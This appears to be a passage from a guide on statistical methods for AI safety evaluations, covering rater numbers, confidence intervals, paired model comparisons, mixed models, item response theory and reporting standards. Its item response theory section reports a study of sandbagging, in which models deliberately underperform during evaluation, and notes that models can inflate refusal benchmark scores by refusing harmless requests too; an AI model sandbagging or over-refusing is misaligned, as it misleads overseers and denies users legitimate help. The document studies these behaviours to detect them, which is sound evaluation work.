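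Korn and Welty (2026), in *Building better AI benchmarks*, conclude that the usual one to five raters per item are often too few. They explain that adding items helps more when a study scores a model by how often it matches the majority vote, but that a study needs more raters when it scores how well the model reproduces the whole spread of opinion, since five people can't show whether an item splits the population 50–50 or 65–35.

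This is consistent with the earlier arithmetic, because estimating a failure rate is a different task from comparing how well two models imitate a crowd. The simulated models also gave as many responses per item as the human raters did, so some of the benefit of "more raters" may have come from sampling the models more often. 1,000 labels were enough only on the best measure for each dataset, so a researcher who picks a different measure may need far more.

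Other studies also disagree about how many ratings to collect per item. Homan, Korn and colleagues found in *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* that, for a fixed budget, collecting as many as 100 responses per item can give more reproducible results than collecting fewer. *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) found that rating each document once consistently gave more stable rankings than rating half as many documents twice.

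The simulator in *Forest vs Tree* also draws every label afresh, so it has no consistently strict or lenient raters. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) tracked raters' behaviour across items and found that significant results required a larger budget as a result. On one measure, the best number of raters per DICES conversation rose from 40 to 100.

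### Intervals for small counts

The usual 95% interval for a failure rate is the observed rate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. It relies on the normal approximation, which works badly when there are few outputs or when failures are very rare or very common. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) bases its formulas for LLM evaluations on this approximation. Sam Bowyer, Laurence Aitchison and Desi Ivanova objected in 2025 that the approximation makes intervals too narrow on benchmarks with fewer than a few hundred items.

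The Wilson interval is a simple replacement. If a share $\hat{p}$ of $n$ outputs are failures, and $z$ is 1.96, its limits are

$$\frac{\hat{p} + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat{p}(1-\hat{p})}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}}$$

| Result | Normal interval | Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|
| 30 failures in 300 outputs | 6.6% to 13.4% | 7.1% to 13.9% |
| 2 failures in 50 outputs | −1.4% to 9.4% | 1.1% to 13.5% |
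| Judge catches 19 of 20 failures | 85% to 105% | 76% to 99% |
| No failures in 300 outputs | 0% to 0% | 0% to 1.3% |

In the last row, the normal interval suggests that failure is impossible. But a system that fails 1% of the time would get through 300 independent trials without a failure about 5% of the time ($0.99^{300} \approx 0.05$). A common shortcut for the one-sided 95% upper limit is to divide three by the number of trials, which gives 1% here. The Wilson limit of 1.3% is a little higher because it comes from a two-sided interval. Showing that the rate is below 0.1% would take about 3,000 trials without a failure.

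The 1% upper bound holds only if the scorer catches every failure. If it catches only 65% of them and flags nothing in 300 outputs, the true failure rate could be as high as 1.5%.

### Repeated prompts, attackers and judges

All these intervals assume independent outputs. Ten replies to each of 40 prompts make 400 outputs, but replies to the same prompt tend to succeed or fail together. If $m$ outputs share a prompt and the correlation between them is $\rho$, the effective sample size is

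$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

With a correlation of 0.3, the 400 outputs carry as much information as 108 independent ones. At a 10% failure rate, the standard error is 2.9 percentage points, compared with 1.5 if all 400 were independent.

The same formula explains why a large panel of LLM judges can add little information. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* reports that nine judges were equivalent to two independent votes, and attributes this to correlated errors among the judges. By this formula, nine judges would give two effective votes if the average correlation between their errors was about 0.44.

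Attackers are rarely so evenly matched. On the Crucible site, one user made about 18% of all attempts. For uneven groups, researchers can add up the deviations from the average within each group before squaring them:

$$\text{SE} = \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{\sum_{g}\Big(\sum_{i \in g}(x_i - \bar{x})\Big)^2}$$

Here $x_i$ is 1 if attempt $i$ succeeded and 0 if not, $\bar{x}$ is the overall success rate, and $g$ runs over the attackers. Miller recommends clustered standard errors of this kind for benchmarks whose questions come in related groups. One can also resample whole attackers at random with replacement, recalculate the success rate, and repeat this thousands of times to see how much the rate varies. Both methods tend to understate the error when there are few attackers or raters.

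### Comparing two models

Anthropic's *A statistical approach to model evaluations* (2024), which introduces Miller's paper, raises the question of whether one model beats another on a benchmark because it is better or because the choice of questions happened to favour it. Testing both models on the same questions removes much of this element of luck, because a hard question is usually hard for both.

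Take two models that each answer the same 400 prompts. The old one fails on 48 (12%) and the new one on 32 (8%), and both fail on 24 of the same prompts. The new model is better by four points. An analysis that treats the two sets of answers as unrelated gives a standard error of 2.1 points and a 95% interval from −0.1 to 8.1, so the difference could be chance. The paired analysis looks at the difference on each prompt. The old model alone fails on 6% of prompts and the new one alone on 2%, so the standard error is

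$$\sqrt{\frac{0.06 + 0.02 - 0.04^2}{400}} \approx 1.4 \text{ points}$$

and the interval runs from 1.3 to 6.7. The paired interval uses the same disagreements as McNemar's test, but also shows how large the difference might be.

Power is the chance that a study will detect a difference of a given size if it exists. For 80% power at the usual 0.05 level, a paired comparison needs about

$$n = \frac{7.85\,(d - \delta^2)}{\delta^2}$$

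items, where $\delta$ is the difference and $d$ is the share of items on which the two sides get different results. Detecting the four-point difference above takes about 385 prompts. A two-point difference would take about 1,560 if the models still disagreed on 8% of prompts.

When a study compares the sensitivity of a crowd and a benchmark, $n$ is the number of true failures only. In the earlier worked example, the crowd caught 75% of the 80 failures and the benchmark caught 65%, and they disagreed on 30%. A study would need about 228 failures to have an 80% chance of detecting a gap that size. Finding that many would mean labelling about 1,140 outputs at the example's 20% failure rate, or 22,800 at a 1% rate. To avoid labelling so many, researchers usually test sensitivity on a set enriched with failures and then estimate precision at a realistic failure rate.

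Studies that make many comparisons can find some differences by luck. A study that compares four judges with a crowd on hallucination, injection and leakage makes 12 comparisons. If no real differences exist and the tests are independent, there is a 46% chance that at least one p-value will be below 0.05. Holm's method limits that chance to 5%. It compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/12, the next smallest with 0.05/11 and so on, and stops at the first p-value above its threshold. Naming one main comparison in advance loses less statistical power than Holm's method.

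### Modelling items and raters together

A mixed model can account for difficult prompts and strict raters at the same time. If $P$ is the probability that rater $j$ flags a model's reply to prompt $i$, a simple version is

$$\log\frac{P}{1-P} = \beta_0 + \beta_1 x + u_i + v_j$$

Here $x$ is 0 for the old model and 1 for the new one, so $\beta_1$ is the difference between them. The term $u_i$ describes how readily prompt $i$ provokes failures, and $v_j$ describes how strict rater $j$ is. These two terms are called random effects because the analysis treats the prompts and raters as random samples from larger populations and estimates how much each group varies.

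The size of $\beta_1$ is hard to interpret on its own. If $\beta_0$ is −2 and $\beta_1$ is 0.5, an average rater flags 12% of the old model's replies to an average prompt and 18% of the new model's. A strict rater with a $v_j$ of 0.8 flags 23% and 33%. Researchers should therefore convert the results back to failure rates before publishing them.

Even with a mixed model, it is hard to tell strict raters from an unsafe LLM if each rater sees outputs from only one LLM. The simple version also assumes that the difference between the LLMs is the same on every prompt. If the new LLM does better on some prompts and worse on others, the interval for $\beta_1$ will be too narrow unless the analysis includes another random effect for that variation.

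NIST's 2026 work on statistical models for AI evaluation uses mixed models to separate an AI model's accuracy on the benchmark's own questions from its accuracy on the wider set of questions that the benchmark represents. A single score does not distinguish between the two. The second estimate has a wider margin of error, and it is usually the one a company needs when deciding whether to release a product.

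### Item response theory and eight safety benchmarks

Item response theory, which comes from the study of human exams, also estimates how sharply each item separates test-takers. Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, applied it to 192 language models and eight safety benchmarks with 5,255 items. Two of the four researchers work at the UK AI Security Institute. In their model, rewritten here so that it gives the probability of a failure,

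$$P(\text{failure}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{a(\theta - b)}}$$

where $\theta$ is how well the model does on that benchmark overall, $b$ is the item's difficulty and $a$ is its discrimination, meaning how sharply the failure rate changes around that difficulty. An item provides $a^2P(1-P)$ units of information, which is greatest when the model is equally likely to pass or fail. With a discrimination of 2, an item that matches the model's level tells researchers about 14 times as much as one that is two units too easy.

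The eight benchmarks measured more than one kind of safety. One underlying factor explained 47% of the variation between models, while three explained 77%. The researchers call these three refusal strictness, truthfulness and contextual harm. HarmBench and SORRY-Bench, which both reward refusing harmful requests, had a correlation of 0.89. Both had strong negative correlations with OR-Bench-Hard, which rewards answering harmless requests that only look harmful. A model can therefore raise its HarmBench and SORRY-Bench scores by refusing more requests of every kind. Truthfulness was almost unrelated to refusal strictness, so a model's refusal score is a poor predictor of how often it hallucinates.

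The factor names are only rough descriptions, as Fonseca Rivera and colleagues acknowledge. For instance, the truthfulness factor includes Do-Not-Answer, which tests whether a model refuses harmful requests. None of the eight benchmarks focuses on prompt injection or on leaks by agents.

The method can also shorten a test. An adaptive test gives the model the most informative item, updates the estimate of $\theta$ and uses it to choose the next item. On three benchmarks, about ten items chosen this way predicted the full score with 18–34% less error than ten random items. The advantage shrinks quickly as items are added, and with 50 items, random selection did at least as well on five of the eight benchmarks.

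Experts could study ten replies closely, which could make human labelling affordable even for frequent tests. But choosing the items requires results from many earlier models, which a company testing a single application won't have. The short tests also reproduce the scores of each benchmark's own automated scorer, including its mistakes. Ten items are also far too few to catch rare failures.

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues also looked for sandbagging, in which a model behaves differently because it is being evaluated. They told models to be as cautious as possible on either the whole test or only certain items. A check for improbable patterns, such as failing easy items while passing hard ones, detected 80–100% of the models that were cautious only on certain items, at a false-alarm rate of 10%. It detected only 35% of those that were cautious throughout, though comparing models with their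 own earlier scores caught most of the rest. If sandbagging is rare, most flags will be false alarms, so a flag justifies investigation but doesn't prove sandbagging. A model trained to hide its behaviour might also be harder to catch than one following a prompt.

### What to report

Developers base decisions on these results. Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (November 2026), a guide to designing, running and reporting safety tests, notes that calling a model "safer than its predecessor" means that it scored better on a set of tests somebody built. The claim is therefore only as good as the tests. *What we look for in a wellbeing evaluation*, Anthropic's guidance for research it funds, asks researchers to state exactly what counts as a pass or a fail, and to count needless refusals as failures as well as harmful replies.

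Published work often omits the details needed to check it. Yu and colleagues found that 94% of the safety benchmarks they reviewed acknowledge uncertainty, but typically in a disclaimer. One of these benchmarks, AIR 2024, reports an 89% refusal rate without an interval. With 100 prompts, the 95% Wilson interval for that rate would be 81% to 94%, and with 5,000 prompts it would be 88% to 90%.

Model names can also be ambiguous, because a developer can update a model without renaming it. In *Chasing Shadows*, Evertz, Risse and colleagues reviewed 72 papers on LLMs and security and found at least one of nine common pitfalls in every paper. More than a fifth of the papers didn't identify their models precisely enough. In the researchers' own experiments, a model's version and quantisation (how coarsely its numbers are stored) affected its resistance to jailbreaks and its precision and sensitivity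 as a detector.

Surveys also need a rule for how to count missing answers. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed a risk report by Anthropic and found that the report's survey summary had counted a missing response as a negative one. One such error can noticeably change the result of a small survey, and readers can find it only if they can see the individual responses.

The table lists what a study comparing people with an automated benchmark should publish.

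| What to report | What a reader cannot check without it |
|---|---|
| **Model version:** exact snapshot, access date, settings and quantisation, for the tested model and the judge | Whether a repeat of the study is testing the same system |
| **Item sampling:** where the prompts came from and how researchers chose outputs for labelling | Whether the failure rate applies to ordinary use or only to outputs that a judge had already flagged |
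| **Rater pool and pay:** number of raters, recruitment, training and hourly rate | Whether raters had the knowledge and time for the task, and how far one strict rater could shift the result |
| **Instructions:** the full wording given to people and to the judge | Whether both sides used the same definition of a failure |
| **Blinding:** what raters knew about the judge's labels and each other's | Whether raters reached their verdicts independently |
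| **Labels per item:** how many, and the rule for combining them | Whether a majority vote concealed a close split or outvoted the one rater who spotted a failure |
| **Exclusions:** raters and outputs removed, with reasons, and the treatment of "cannot tell" | Whether dropping awkward cases changed the failure rate |
| **Agreement:** the table of counts, with separate figures for positives and negatives | Whether high agreement came mostly from outputs that nobody flagged |
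| **Judge errors:** sensitivity and specificity for each tested model | How many failures the judge missed, and whether it was harsher on one model than another |
| **Denominators:** attempts, scenarios, attackers or outputs | Whether two success rates measure the same thing |
| **Intervals:** the method, and any grouping by prompt, attacker or rater | Whether chance could explain a difference |
| **Cost:** hours of labour, fees and computing | Whether the same money would have found more failures if spent another way |
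| **Released data:** outputs and individual labels, with anonymous rater codes and any real personal information removed | Whether the researchers' calculations are right, and whether a different analysis would change the conclusion |
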